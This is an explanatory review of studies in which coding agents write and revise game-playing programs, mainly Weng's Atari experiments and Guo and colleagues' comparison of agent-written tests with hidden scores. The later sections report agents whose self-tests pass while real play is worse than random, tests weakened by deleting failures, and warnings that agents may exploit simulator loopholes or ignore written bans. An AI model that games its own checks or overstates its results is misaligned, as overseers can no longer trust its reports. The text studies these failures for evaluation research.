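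The model in that loop also writes its own evaluation function, which supplies extra measurements of how each attempt went. These help the model decide what to change but don't affect which program is selected as the best, so the loop gets some benefit from self-evaluation without having to trust it. The loop did worst on simulated bodies that the program must control by setting the force at every joint, where good behaviour is hard to express as a few readable rules.

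### How much play to show before each edit

A model can only fix faults it can detect, and a longer trace may reveal more of them. But a longer trace also takes up more of the model's input, and the extra detail can obscure the relevant part. Nie and colleagues call the number of steps the model is given before an edit the credit horizon, after the problem of working out which earlier action deserves credit for a reward.

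The researchers compared two extremes of how much play the model saw before editing the program. They used eight Atari games, with five trials per game and the same starting program in both conditions. In the short condition, the model saw one observation, one action and the immediate reward. In the long condition, it saw 400 steps of Pong, 300 of Breakout, 25 of Space Invaders or 100 of each of the other five games. The researchers then scored the finished programs on much longer runs, mostly of 4,000 steps or more.

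Longer traces did better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix. Single steps did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest.

In Space Invaders a shot takes time to hit an alien, so the reward arrives several steps after the decision that earned it, and a single step can't show both. For Freeway, Nie and colleagues suggest that frequent edits help. That explanation is less convincing, because their appendix lists a single edit count for each game, apparently for both conditions. The short condition would then have had more edits per second of play but no more in total. An even split is also the most likely result if trace length makes no real difference and either condition is equally likely to win each game. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that longer traces are always better, but it doesn't show which games need them.

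The short condition's success is surprising. In Seaquest, the model made 30 edits, so it received data from only 30 decisions, or two seconds of play, which is too little to learn much about sharks, divers and oxygen. Most of the game knowledge in those programs must have come from the notes in the code and from the model's training data.

The Atari runs date from early 2025. In 2026, Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, which rewrote the code that lets another model carry out command-line tasks. In one setting, the rewritten code solved 12 of 15 test tasks when Sonnet 5 had seen half of each trace, 7 when it had seen a tenth and 6 when it had seen the full trace. With a different starting program, half and full traces both led to 9 solved tasks. Each result comes from one attempt per task, so differences of one or two tasks are not meaningful, but the large differences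 suggest that trace length still matters with a stronger model.

### Storing lessons as written advice

An agent can also keep what it learns as advice to itself. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 23 Atari games. It used AtariARI to turn the console's memory into sentences, which a language model read before picking each action. In the version with reflection, the model reviewed its reasoning and rewards at the end of each episode and wrote down what to do differently. It received up to three of these notes at the start of the next episode.

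The notes helped only in some games and with some models. Game manuals and recordings of expert play helped much more reliably, with average gains above 100 percent. Those gains started from a very low base, since more than 90 percent of the combinations tested stayed below a tenth of human performance.

This is weak evidence against written reflection in general. The three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a small model that plays badly may also be bad at explaining why. Li and colleagues designed the benchmark for games of up to 100,000 steps but stopped each run at 1,000 to save money. Even so, the experiments used about 820,000 minutes of processor time, more than a year and a half on a single chip, because the model had to read and answer at every step. The model also has to apply written advice correctly every time, whereas a corrected line of code does the same thing on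 every frame.

### Program or trained controller

In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by a language model with models that act directly. They used GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The agent receives only the screen as input, and the game keeps running while it computes its next action. They trained a controller with 2 billion parameters on 395 other games to play directly. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the programs between attempts, and these then played without calling the model.

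The loop worked best in a run of Edge Surf, a game with a target of 800 points. The controller scored 485 in its recorded attempt. The larger model used the recording to write a program that scored 751, then a revised version that scored 893.

Over all 170 tasks, the programs made 47.80 percent average progress towards the goal and the controller made 30.90 percent, but the two had different budgets. The controller played one episode of 180 seconds. The model that wrote the programs could submit up to eight versions, each of which played for up to 60 seconds, and it usually started from a recording of the controller's play. Only the best version counted, and the researchers identified it with a score that the model never saw. The result therefore measures how good the model's best program was, but not whether the model would have selected it.

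Most of the advantage disappears when the controller also gets several tries. Qiu and colleagues ran it four times per task, and the best of the four runs averaged 44.57 percent, which reduces the gap from about 17 points to about 3.

| Type of game | Controller, average run | Controller, best of four | Program, best of up to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 27.40 | 36.62 | 42.80 |
| Platformer | 22.76 | 37.41 | 28.76 |
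| Puzzle | 35.74 | 53.10 | 70.81 |
| Runner | 43.41 | 51.81 | 53.22 |
| Simulation | 19.81 | 43.35 | 43.51 |
| All 170 tasks | 30.90 | 44.57 | 47.80 |

The comparison in the last two columns still isn't exact, because four controller episodes total 720 seconds of play, while eight program attempts total at most 480. But it suggests that programs have a real advantage in puzzles, where code can search through possible moves, and little or none in runners and simulations. In platformers, the controller does better.

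The model that wrote the programs was also much larger than the controller. On 31 of the tasks, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B play directly as well. Its programs averaged 32.30 percent, and its best form of direct play averaged 26.46 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero, running from −1.60 to 13.15 points. The best of four direct episodes averaged 36.89 percent, higher than the programs.

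#### Learning in weights

The other way to improve a controller is to train it further. Qiu and colleagues tried this on Stack, a game in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower, aiming for 30 layers. GPT-6 Astra ran the training. It built a simulator, prepared examples and revised the procedure after each evaluation. The controller's average height in the real game rose from 1.75 layers to 3.25.

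A human-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 simulator games, while the best trained controller averaged 4 layers. The images therefore contained enough information to play well. However, the program's author knew how the simulator drew its blocks, which the trained controller had to learn. One game with four test episodes per controller is also limited evidence for preferring code to weights in general.

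#### Getting stuck on a bad idea

Small edits can keep improving a program that rests on the wrong idea. In a Snake task with a goal of six apples, one copy of the model tried to estimate the snake's speed from pixels. Its first four programs ate 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples, although it adjusted the details each time. It then saw another copy's code, which treated the screen as a grid and planned a path through it. It adopted that approach, and its next four programs ate 6, 6, 4 and 6 apples.

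Teams of four copies that shared code and reviewed each other's work halfway through averaged 59.82 percent progress over the 170 tasks, less than the 65.21 percent averaged by the best of four independent runs with the same total limits. Independent runs try a wider range of ideas, which seems to help more than fixing the ones that fail.

### Revising a program against writing it once

In the GameWorld experiment, Qiu and colleagues got useful programs from pixels alone, whereas programs in PlayScriptBench nearly always failed when they had to find the objects themselves. The two studies used different games, models and scoring, and they also gave the model different chances to correct its mistakes. Tong and colleagues allowed about five model calls per game in PlayScriptBench. In GameWorld, the model could test its image-processing code on saved screenshots, watch the program fail and try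 again. One look at a recording makes it easy to fix a function that mistakes a cloud for an obstacle, which is an error that is hard to avoid beforehand.

Writing a program once takes far less computation than querying the model throughout a game. For ten games with Qwen 3.6 Plus, Tong and colleagues needed 5 model calls and 27,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per game to produce the program. Asking the same model what it saw every tenth of a second took 2,141 calls and 22.7 million tokens. The program also scored higher, 0.600 against 0.357, but only because it was given the correct objects. With the model's own object-finding code it scored 0.052, so on equal terms repeated querying scored much higher.

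## Heuristic learning on Breakout and on 57 Atari games

Kuang and colleagues stopped after 20 edits, with a Breakout program that scored 353. In May 2026, Jiayi Weng described a longer process that reached the maximum score of 864, followed by an unattended run of the same method on all 57 standard Atari games. Weng, who maintains the EnvPool library for running many game environments at once, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.4. Codex could see the true game score throughout, so the experiment tests how well a coding agent can improve a program when it has reliable feedback.

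### What the agent maintains

In heuristic learning, Weng's name for a coding agent's repeated edits to a software system without neural-network training, the feedback can be game rewards, failed tests, logs, video replays or comments from a person. The policy is only one part of what the agent maintains. The rest includes:

- **Detectors**, which turn the screen image or console memory into useful facts, such as the position of the ball.
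- **Tests and replays**, which show whether an edit has broken something that used to work.
- **Trial records**, with the score, settings and number of game steps for each attempt.
- **Notes**, such as why an attempt failed and which ideas are not worth trying again.

Weng calls the whole collection a heuristic system. The main argument for it is that coding agents make large rule-based programs much easier to maintain. People wrote such programs long before language models, but each new rule tended to fix one case and break another, until nobody dared to delete anything.

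Weng also hopes that heuristic learning can reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Tests that every new version must pass can preserve a program's old skills. This protection depends on the tests, and Weng lists several ways it can fail. For example, a policy may exploit a test that is too narrow, or a misleading note may repeatedly send the agent in the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues later found that high scores on agent-written tests can occur alongside poor play.

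### Breakout from 99 to 864

Weng first asked Codex to write a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. A low score alone didn't show whether the program had misunderstood the controls, misread the screen or followed a bad plan. Weng then asked Codex to maintain the whole loop of testing the controls, writing detectors, playing full games, recording results, studying failures and simplifying the code.

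Codex first used colour to find the paddle, ball and bricks in the screen image. It compared their positions with the console's 128 bytes of memory to work out which bytes stored them. It also found which action numbers moved the paddle left and right. These tests took 9,532 game steps. The first real program predicted where the ball would land and scored 99.

The score rose from 99 to 387 after an edit logged only as the removal of a "tunnel offset". This was apparently a shift in the paddle's target, meant to send the ball towards one part of the wall. Without it, the program was much better at returning the ball.

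The program scored 387 without clearing the first wall, which is worth 432 points. That score was still more than 12 times the human reference and close to the deep Q-network's average of 401. The paddle returned the ball every time, but the ball was following a repeating path that hit no new bricks. The log's step count rises by exactly 27,000 between the two versions, which is also the time limit in Weng's command for the 387-point game. The game seems to have ended because time ran out, with the ball still in play.

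Codex found the fault by studying the video and a record of the last few dozen steps. Someone looking only at the score might have tried to make the paddle more accurate, which would not have helped.

Codex raised the score from 387 to 507 by adding a rule to break the loop. After 1,024 steps without a reward, the program shifts its target 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side in turn, changing the shift every 256 steps. The ball then hits a different part of the paddle and leaves at a different angle.

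The next fix raised the score from 507 to 839. The program had been aiming too far ahead of fast balls that had already dropped to the paddle's level, so the paddle drifted away. Codex reduced the lead from six steps of the ball's sideways movement to three. For a ball moving 4 pixels sideways per step, the paddle now aimed 12 pixels ahead instead of 24.

**From 839 to 864.** With few bricks left, the rule for breaking loops sometimes pulled the paddle away just as the ball arrived. Codex changed the program so that, after the first wall, the shift shrinks as the ball gets close. If the ball is $n$ steps from the paddle, the program uses

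$$\text{shift} \times \min\left(1, \frac{n}{8}\right).$$

A 12-pixel shift is thus still 12 pixels when the ball is eight steps away, but falls to 6 pixels at four steps and to zero when the ball arrives. Codex also added a two-pixel correction for the delay between an action and the paddle's movement.

#### Which edits explain the gains

Weng published commands that recreate each stage. The commands for 387 and 507 differ only in the rule for breaking loops, and the commands for 507 and 839 differ only in the treatment of fast balls. Comparing these stages gives better evidence of what helped than the agent's own account.

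The last step is harder to interpret because its command turns on both edits, adds a bias based on where the remaining bricks are, and raises the time limit from 27,000 steps to 108,000. Some of the last 25 points may have come from the bias or the extra time.

Each command also runs only one game. In Breakout, a small change in one return alters every later bounce, so an edit can raise the score in a single game by luck. The case for the first fix is strong because the repeating path at 387 is visible on video. The jump from 507 to 839 would be more convincing if it were an average over many games that develop differently.

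### From console memory to screen images

Codex then adapted the program to use only the screen image. It kept the rules for moving the paddle and replaced the code that read positions from memory with code that found the objects by colour. The new version scored 310, then 428, and 864 once it applied the shrinking shift from the start of the game. This took seven games and 14,504 steps.

That figure counts the steps needed to adapt a finished strategy to a new kind of input. Codex had already worked out how to predict the landing point, break loops and release the shift using console memory. The memory version had used 43,303 steps when it reached a score of 387, before the later fixes. Weng warns against describing the result as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps.

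### The batch of 57 games

Breakout is easy to describe with geometry, and Weng had chosen it and watched the results. The larger experiment removed both advantages by using 57 games and giving Codex no hints along the way. For each game, Codex worked three times from screen images and three times with access to console memory, for a total of 342 runs.

Every run received the same instructions, apart from the name of the game, the type of input and the number of the repeat:

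- Write a policy by hand and do not train a neural network.
- Do not read the game's source code, tests or hidden state.
- Count every step of play, including steps used for testing and debugging.
- Continue until the budget of 20 million frames runs out, even if the score has stopped rising.
- After each new best score, simplify the code and keep the simpler version only if the score holds up.

Twenty million frames is about 93 hours of play at the console's normal speed. Weng compared the programs with two published implementations of PPO. The table gives median human-normalized scores.

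| Method | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Programs using screen images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Programs using console memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | clearly lower | 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL | clearly lower | 0.92 |

The programs improved faster at first, but PPO had overtaken them by 10 million steps. The programs may have led early because Codex could start with a rule such as "move under the ball", whereas PPO had to learn from rewards what the ball was and what each action did. Codex could also use whatever GPT-5.4 had learned about Atari games during training, which the step count doesn't include.

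The programs acted on every frame, so each of their steps may also cover less play than a PPO agent's step. If the PPO agents held each action for the usual four frames, 10 million of their steps covered 40 million frames, and the programs would have used much less game time.

Programs that read images did better than those with access to memory. The instructions banned the agents from looking up what each byte of memory meant. In Breakout, Codex had worked out the meanings of the bytes with the help of the images.

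#### The final median and the best run

With the better type of input for each game, the programs' final median was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for the two PPO implementations. On the learning curves, the PPO implementations scored 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million steps. The method of combining results therefore changes the PPO scores by more than the 0.03 gap between the programs and the weaker implementation. These results suggest that the programs finished in roughly the same range as PPO.

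The higher median of 1.18 comes from the single best of the six runs for each game. Suppose a single run passes the human reference one time in three. The best of six independent runs would pass it with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.91,$$

although no individual run had become more reliable. The figure of 1.18 should therefore not go beside a PPO score without the same selection.

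#### Where code did well and badly

The results varied greatly by game. Both the programs and the trained networks scored far above the human reference in Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack. The programs were relatively strong in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner.

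Weng describes the successful programs as combinations of a few kinds of rule, such as aiming and dodging in shooting games, predicting bounces in catching games, and choosing safe positions in avoidance games. Skiing probably suits code because steering between flags is easy to write as a rule but hard to learn from a delayed penalty.

The reason for PPO's advantage in the other group is less clear. In games such as Atlantis and Video Pinball, a good player can keep scoring for a long time, so a small difference in skill can produce a very large difference in points. Human-normalized scores would then exaggerate how much worse the programs play.

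### The route through Montezuma's Revenge

One of the unattended runs scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Its program essentially follows a fixed route of 86 macro-actions (short blocks of joystick input) without checking where the character is. The route takes 1,769 steps, about half a minute of play.

A score of 400 points is about 0.08 on the human-normalized scale, but it still shows that Codex could find a long sequence of precise moves in a game where most sequences score no points. However, a route that needs exact timing would almost certainly fail with sticky actions.

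The route fits the definition of heuristic learning because it is code that an agent improved through feedback, but it contains no general rule for crossing a room or avoiding a creature. Weng warns against treating it as a general policy for the game, and suggests that such games need programs that can combine short routines, return to earlier states and remember what they have tried.

Weng also expects code to have trouble with complex perception, and cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a large test of recognizing objects in photographs, with pure Python and no neural network. Weng proposes combining code with neural networks, using small networks for perception, code for rules that need quick changes, and a language model to revise the code.

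### How far to trust the scores

The 57-game batch did not use sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues introduced to expose memorized moves, so the scores don't show how well the programs would play a less predictable game.

The final Breakout check has the same weakness, since its three games, which all scored 864, may have been one game repeated. Weng's test on VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, was more informative because the program played with ten different seeds. It scored between 440 and 715.

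Codex wrote the experiment reports, which is more worrying for the explanations than for the scores. The scores came from the game, and Weng published the programs, logs and commands needed to repeat the main results. Weng also reran some of these results. A controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had a record score of 6,146 from one episode. The best of five new episodes reproduced that score, which was about 2 percent above the five-episode average of 6,006.

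The reports are weaker evidence of whether the agents obeyed the instructions. For example, the ban on reading source code was only a written rule, and Weng does not describe checking all 342 runs.

#### What the step count leaves out

Weng's efficiency claim covers only steps of play. As Weng acknowledges, it excludes the computation that Codex used to read logs, watch videos and write code, so the results don't show that heuristic learning takes less computation than PPO overall.

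Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, did measure that cost when they applied the method to simulated fluids. Codex with GPT-5.5 cost an average of $11.90 per task. At that price, the 342 Atari runs would cost about $4,100, but this is only a rough guide because they used another model and much longer runs of play.

The step count can also leave out simulated steps. Before each real step, one version of the Ant controller tried 48 eight-step plans in its own copy of the physics model, which adds 384 simulated steps for each step in the log. The Breakout program doesn't simulate plans this way, so the omission affects Weng's robot results more than the Atari ones.

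### Related experiments by other groups

No published study appears to have repeated the full 57-game batch. Several studies have tested similar methods, and their results support the idea that code can improve quickly, but they also show that edits often fail.

#### Six Atari games with a smaller model

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison on Atari, and its method was developed independently of Weng's. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lists of objects with their positions and velocities. Each run had 20 model calls and 20 episodes. The model rewrote the latest program after each episode, and the researchers kept the best version separately.

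On all six games, the programs beat PPO trained for 100,000 steps. They also beat PPO trained for 20 million steps in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost to it in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. This fits Weng's finding that code gains most when play is limited. The scores are medians over three runs, but only the best episode from each run counts, which favours the programs.

In Pong, one edit raised the score from −8 to 18. The old program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late, so the new one aimed for the ball's expected position five steps later. The model didn't get this idea from play alone, since its instructions for every game already included acting on where objects were going.

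Ahmed and colleagues found that 72 percent of episodes scored below the best so far in the same run, and they present this as evidence that revision is unreliable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a high percentage would be expected even if all 20 programs in a run were equally good and their scores varied at random. In that case, only about 3.6 episodes per run would set a new record, counting the first, and the other 82 percent would fall below the best so far.

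The timing of the best program is better evidence. It typically appeared in episode 5, whereas if all the programs were equally good, it would tend to appear around the middle of the run. The early edits therefore seem to have helped more than the later ones, many of which replaced working rules with worse ones. No program crashed, so checking only that the code ran would have missed all of these failures.

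#### Games with unfamiliar rules

Language models have probably seen many descriptions of Breakout. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, used 12 less familiar games from a university programming competition. Agents read the rules, wrote programs and revised them after matches against 1,920 archived programs by human entrants. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, came first in six games, and no agent came first in the other six.

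The agents did better in games with shorter rules. In five of the six games with the shortest rules, at least one agent came first, compared with only one of the six with the longest. Breakout's simple rules may also have helped Codex reach the maximum score.

Yang and colleagues also followed the model GLM-5.3 through one run of each game. It reached first place in four, improved with setbacks in five and got stuck in three. In Dorado, a game about mining and armies, it climbed from 41st place to second. A change that concentrated upgrades on two heroes moved it from 14th to third, while two other changes dropped it to 46th and 43rd. It recovered by going back to its best earlier program, which it could identify because the competition supplied the rankings.

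#### Stricter rules in fluid control

Garnier and colleagues addressed some of the gaps in Weng's comparison. They gave the coding agent and the reinforcement learning methods the same simulation budget and counted the steps from attempts the agent abandoned early. They also rejected programs that read hidden variables, changed the reward or copied the simulator to look ahead. They warn that without such rules, an agent may exploit loopholes in the simulator instead of learning to control the flow.

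Under these conditions, the best program beat the best trained network on eight of 13 tasks, tied on two and lost on three. The average normalized score on seven of the tasks varied widely by model, from 0.50 with Gemini 3 Pro to 0.88 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.13 with GPT-5.5. Weng tested only GPT-5.4, so the Atari medians may reflect that model's ability as much as the strength of heuristic learning.

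## When the agent writes its own tests: self-scores against hidden scores

In Weng's Breakout experiment, Codex could check every edit against the real game score. In July 2026, Guo and colleagues studied agents that had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. In the main comparison, all 35 final programs had a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 scored below random play.

### One round of the experiment

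Each run starts with a weak program and a first set of tests, and lasts ten rounds. The program is in a file called `policy.py` and the tests are in `tests.py`. A round goes as follows:

1. The language model reads both files, the results of its earlier tests and a record of which earlier edits the system kept.
2. It submits new versions of both files.
3. The new tests run on the new program and produce the self-score, usually the share of tests passed.
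4. The experimenters measure the program's hidden score, which never enters a file or prompt that the model can read.

The hidden score for a final program is its average score over thirty full games with dynamics the agent has not seen, such as sticky actions.

These runs had no acceptance gate, so every new pair of files replaced the old pair. The self-score could therefore affect the outcome only by influencing what the model edited next.

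Because the agent changes its tests along with the program, self-scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Suppose a program passes 18 of 20 tests, for a self-score of 0.90. If the agent then deletes the two failed tests without changing the program, the self-score rises to 1.00. A real improvement to the program could produce the same rise. Running the old and new programs on the same tests would distinguish the two cases, as long as those tests measured something useful.

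### Results by game

The table gives each final program's hidden score, with its self-score in brackets. Bold type marks hidden scores below random play.

| Model | Breakout | Pong | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | −20.7 | 307.3 | 148.0 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 (0.94) | **−21.0** (0.91) | **203.7** (0.97) | 310.0 (0.96) | 110.0 (0.71) |
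| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 (0.91) | −16.2 (0.90) | 1,572.3 (0.81) | 282.3 (0.86) | 71.3 (0.70) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 (0.77) | **−21.0** (0.83) | 364.4 (0.88) | **136.8** (0.92) | **0.0** (0.75) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 (1.00) | **−21.0** (0.96) | 345.3 (0.92) | **69.8** (0.92) | 80.0 (1.00) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | **0.0** (0.92) | **−21.0** (0.92) | **180.0** (0.93) | **0.0** (0.95) | **0.0** (0.96) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 (1.00) | **−21.0** (0.96) | 550.3 (1.00) | 270.0 (0.96) | 100.0 (1.00) |
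| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 (1.00) | **−21.0** (1.00) | 879.0 (1.00) | 271.8 (1.00) | **0.0** (1.00) |

GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score in all five games, but its Pong program lost every hidden game 21–0 and its Seaquest program never scored a point. Qwen3.6-Plus had an average self-score of 0.94, and all five of its programs did worse than random play. Gemini-3-Flash had a lower average self-score, 0.84, but wrote the best programs for Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

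Of the 15 programs that scored below random play, six are the Pong programs, which missed the random score by only 0.3 points, and another four came from Qwen3.6-Plus. Without Pong and Qwen3.6-Plus, five of 24 programs scored below random play, with self-scores from 0.75 to 1.00. The problem is therefore not confined to one game or one model, though it is less common than 15 out of 35 suggests.

Self-scores were also a poor guide to which model had written the better program. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between self-scores and hidden scores was 0.22 in both Breakout and Space Invaders, −0.08 in Seaquest and −0.09 in Ms. Pac-Man. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

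A perfect self-score may be weak evidence that a program does no worse than random play. Outside Pong, only one of the nine programs with a self-score of 1.00 did worse than random play, compared with eight of the other 19. A difference at least this large in favour of perfect self-scores would occur by chance about one time in nine. It could also arise if stronger models both write better programs and more often pass their own tests.

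### Failing to find good play and losing it

An agent can end with a low score for two reasons. It may never find a good way to play, which Guo and colleagues call failure to discover, or it may find one and later edit it away, which is failure to retain. Telling the two apart requires the hidden scores from earlier rounds.

In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly failed to retain its gains. Its hidden score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The pass rate on its self-tests stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the tests did not reveal either drop to the model.

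The drop from 17.6 to 7.5 is probably too large to be luck. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write small networks to play Breakout, and their scores varied from game to game with a standard deviation of about 60 percent of the average. If DeepSeek's programs varied as much, and each score in the run is an average of thirty games, that drop is nearly five standard errors. The drop from 18.1 to 12.2 is about two and a half standard errors, and it is less certain because 18.1 is the highest of several noisy measurements.

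For four models, Guo and colleagues also report how far the hidden score in Breakout had fallen from its peak by the end of an unprotected run. Adding this drop to the final score gives the peak.

| Model | Peak | Final | Share of peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.0 | 12.2 | 32% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 19.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |

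MiniMax-M2.7 mostly failed to find good programs, and even its best scored barely above random play. The other three models found programs that scored 17 to 20, then lost a third to a half or more of those points, though noise somewhat inflates their peak scores. Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker agents tend to overwrite good strategies while stronger ones are more stable. These four runs don't support that very well, because GPT-5.5, presumably one of the strongest models in the group, lost a larger share of its peak score than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

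Agents can also get worse at a game even when they see the true score. In the six-game experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the model received the real return after each episode, and 28 percent of episodes still scored more than a quarter below the previous one. Luck explains some of those drops, since each score came from a single episode. But a language model can evidently make bad edits even when its feedback is accurate. With a real score, the agent at least has a chance to notice the damage and undo it.

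### How a bad program passes its tests

Guo and colleagues give three main reasons why bad programs get high self-scores: the test cases are easy, the measures cover only part of the task, or the tests contain the same mistake as the program. They do not count how often each occurs, but Breakout can illustrate how each could work.

An agent's own tests may cover only easy cases, such as checking that the program moves right when the ball is to the right of the paddle. A program could pass a hundred such tests and still score 0 in a real game because it never serves the ball. Kundu documented a fault of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 had five chances to try its network in the game, and on the fifth it found that a sign was wrong. It saved a corrected version but had no chances left to try it. The corrected network always ranked doing nothing above pressing the button, so all 100 evaluation games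 ran to the time limit with no points. The best version it had tried would have scored 31.7.

A test might measure only part of what the game requires, such as how accurately the program predicts the ball's landing point. Weng's program would have done very well on such a test even while it was stuck at 387 points, returning every ball but hitting no new bricks.

When a model writes both a program and its tests, the same mistake can appear in both. In Breakout, action 3 moves the paddle left. If the model treats action 3 as a move to the right, it will write a program that chooses action 3 when the ball is on the right, and a test that expects action 3. The program passes the test but moves the paddle away from the ball. Adding more tests based on the same mistake raises the number of passes without exposing the error.

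Studies of other coding tasks have found the same faults. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5 percent), the program and the calculation used to check it shared an unvalidated assumption or error. In another 15, the agent changed the program after its last test and submitted it without retesting, much as Claude did in Breakout. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write checking programs, describes "confirmatory self-testing." Some of the checkers rejected valid solutions because of a restriction that the task didn't justify. In eight of 16 cases, the agent had tested its checker only on solutions that already met the restriction.

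All of this can happen without any intent to cheat, because an agent that writes tests from its own understanding of the game will leave out whatever it has misunderstood.

### Two rules for stricter tests

One possible remedy is to restrict how the agent writes its tests. Guo and colleagues tried two rules in Breakout. The first allowed the agent to make its tests stricter but never weaker. The second required the agent's own check to show that the new program beat a trivial baseline. The table gives the mean hidden score of three runs, with the self-score in brackets.

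| Model | No rule | Tests only get stricter | Must beat trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 (0.94) | 4.5 (0.95) | 3.0 (0.98) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 (0.91) | 8.4 (0.89) | 8.1 (0.78) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 (0.77) | 2.4 (0.93) | 3.9 (0.88) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 (0.99) | 9.3 (0.98) | 8.5 (0.98) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 (1.00) | 11.7 (0.91) | 7.9 (0.96) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 (1.00) | 7.2 (0.96) | 5.4 (1.00) |

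Each rule led to lower hidden scores than no rule for four of the six models. Under the first rule, MiniMax-M2.7 had a mean hidden score of 2.4 with a half-range of 3.6, so its best and worst runs were 7.2 points apart. The three scores also add up to 7.2, and Breakout scores can't be negative, so two of the three programs must have scored almost exactly 0. The average self-score of those three runs was 0.93.

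Neither rule addresses the causes described above. An agent can obey the first by adding harder versions of the same steering test. That rule may also do harm if an early test requires the wrong behaviour, because the agent may be unable to remove it. The second rule is very easy to satisfy. If an edit cuts a program's score from 18 to 8, the new program still easily beats a baseline near 1.7. A useful check would compare the new program with the one it replaces.

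The results are much stronger evidence that the rules don't help than that they lower scores. A rule with no effect would still score lower than no rule for at least four of six models about a third of the time. For GPT-5.5, the scores with no rule and with the first rule differ by only 0.2 points. Across all six models, the average is 9.1 with no rule, 7.3 with the first and 6.1 with the second. Much of that difference comes from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose scores without a rule varied enormously from run to run. Excluding that model, the averages are 7.1, 6.8 and 5.7.

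### A pass rate is not a forecast

The self-score of 0.94 is a share of tests passed and the hidden score of 9.0 is a number of points, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show overconfidence. A program can pass 94 percent of a set of steering tests and still score 9 in a full game. Researchers could show that the deep Q-network's value predictions were too high because they were in the same units as the rewards it later earned. They could measure overconfidence the same way here by asking the agent to predict its average game score.

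The verifier–deployment gap therefore describes a pattern, and researchers can't calculate it by subtracting one score from the other. Its apparent size depends on how they rescale the game score. In one chart, Guo and colleagues divide each Breakout score by the highest mean among the models, 19.1. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro then gets 1.00 and appears to have no gap, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets 0.47. On the human-normalized scale, the same two programs get 0.60 and 0.25.

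Looking at changes within a run avoids this problem. If the hidden score falls by more than half while the self-score stays near 1.00, the tests have failed to detect the drop, whatever the units. The DeepSeek run is therefore more convincing than the comparison of final scores, although it is a single run that Guo and colleagues chose as an illustration.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a task where both scores are pass or fail. *FeatureArc* (2026) did this with coding agents that add features to software in stages. Among attempts at the same stage, 52.9 percent passed the hidden tests when the agent's last self-test had passed, compared with 47.9 percent when it had failed, a difference of only five percentage points.

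Weak tests don't prove that a program is bad, either. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a strong coding agent with precise instructions wrote programs that passed every hidden test suite, although its own tests had gaps. When the researchers planted a security-related fault in one program, all of the agent's tests still passed because none of them checked the affected behavior, which the original program had handled correctly.

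#### The change in dynamics

Because the hidden games used changed dynamics, some programs with low hidden scores may have played well in the ordinary game. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Breakout networks that learned without sticky actions failed when researchers turned sticky actions on.

Changed dynamics are unlikely to explain the worst results, because sticky actions don't stop a competent program from serving the ball or winning a single point in Pong. They more plausibly explain middling scores. They could also explain some of the apparent failures to retain, because an edit that tunes the program to the ordinary game might raise its score there and lower it in the hidden game.

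#### Whether the agents could see the game score

When an agent wrongly reports success, it matters whether the agent could see its real score. An agent that saw the score fall ignored evidence, while one that had only its own tests may understandably have missed the fall.

The agents probably had no direct access to the game score. Guo and colleagues list what the agent sees each round: the program, the tests, the test outputs and the earlier accept-or-reject decisions. The score is not on the list. They also give "hidden training scores" as a possible alternative explanation for the gap, which implies that the agents didn't receive scores from practice games.

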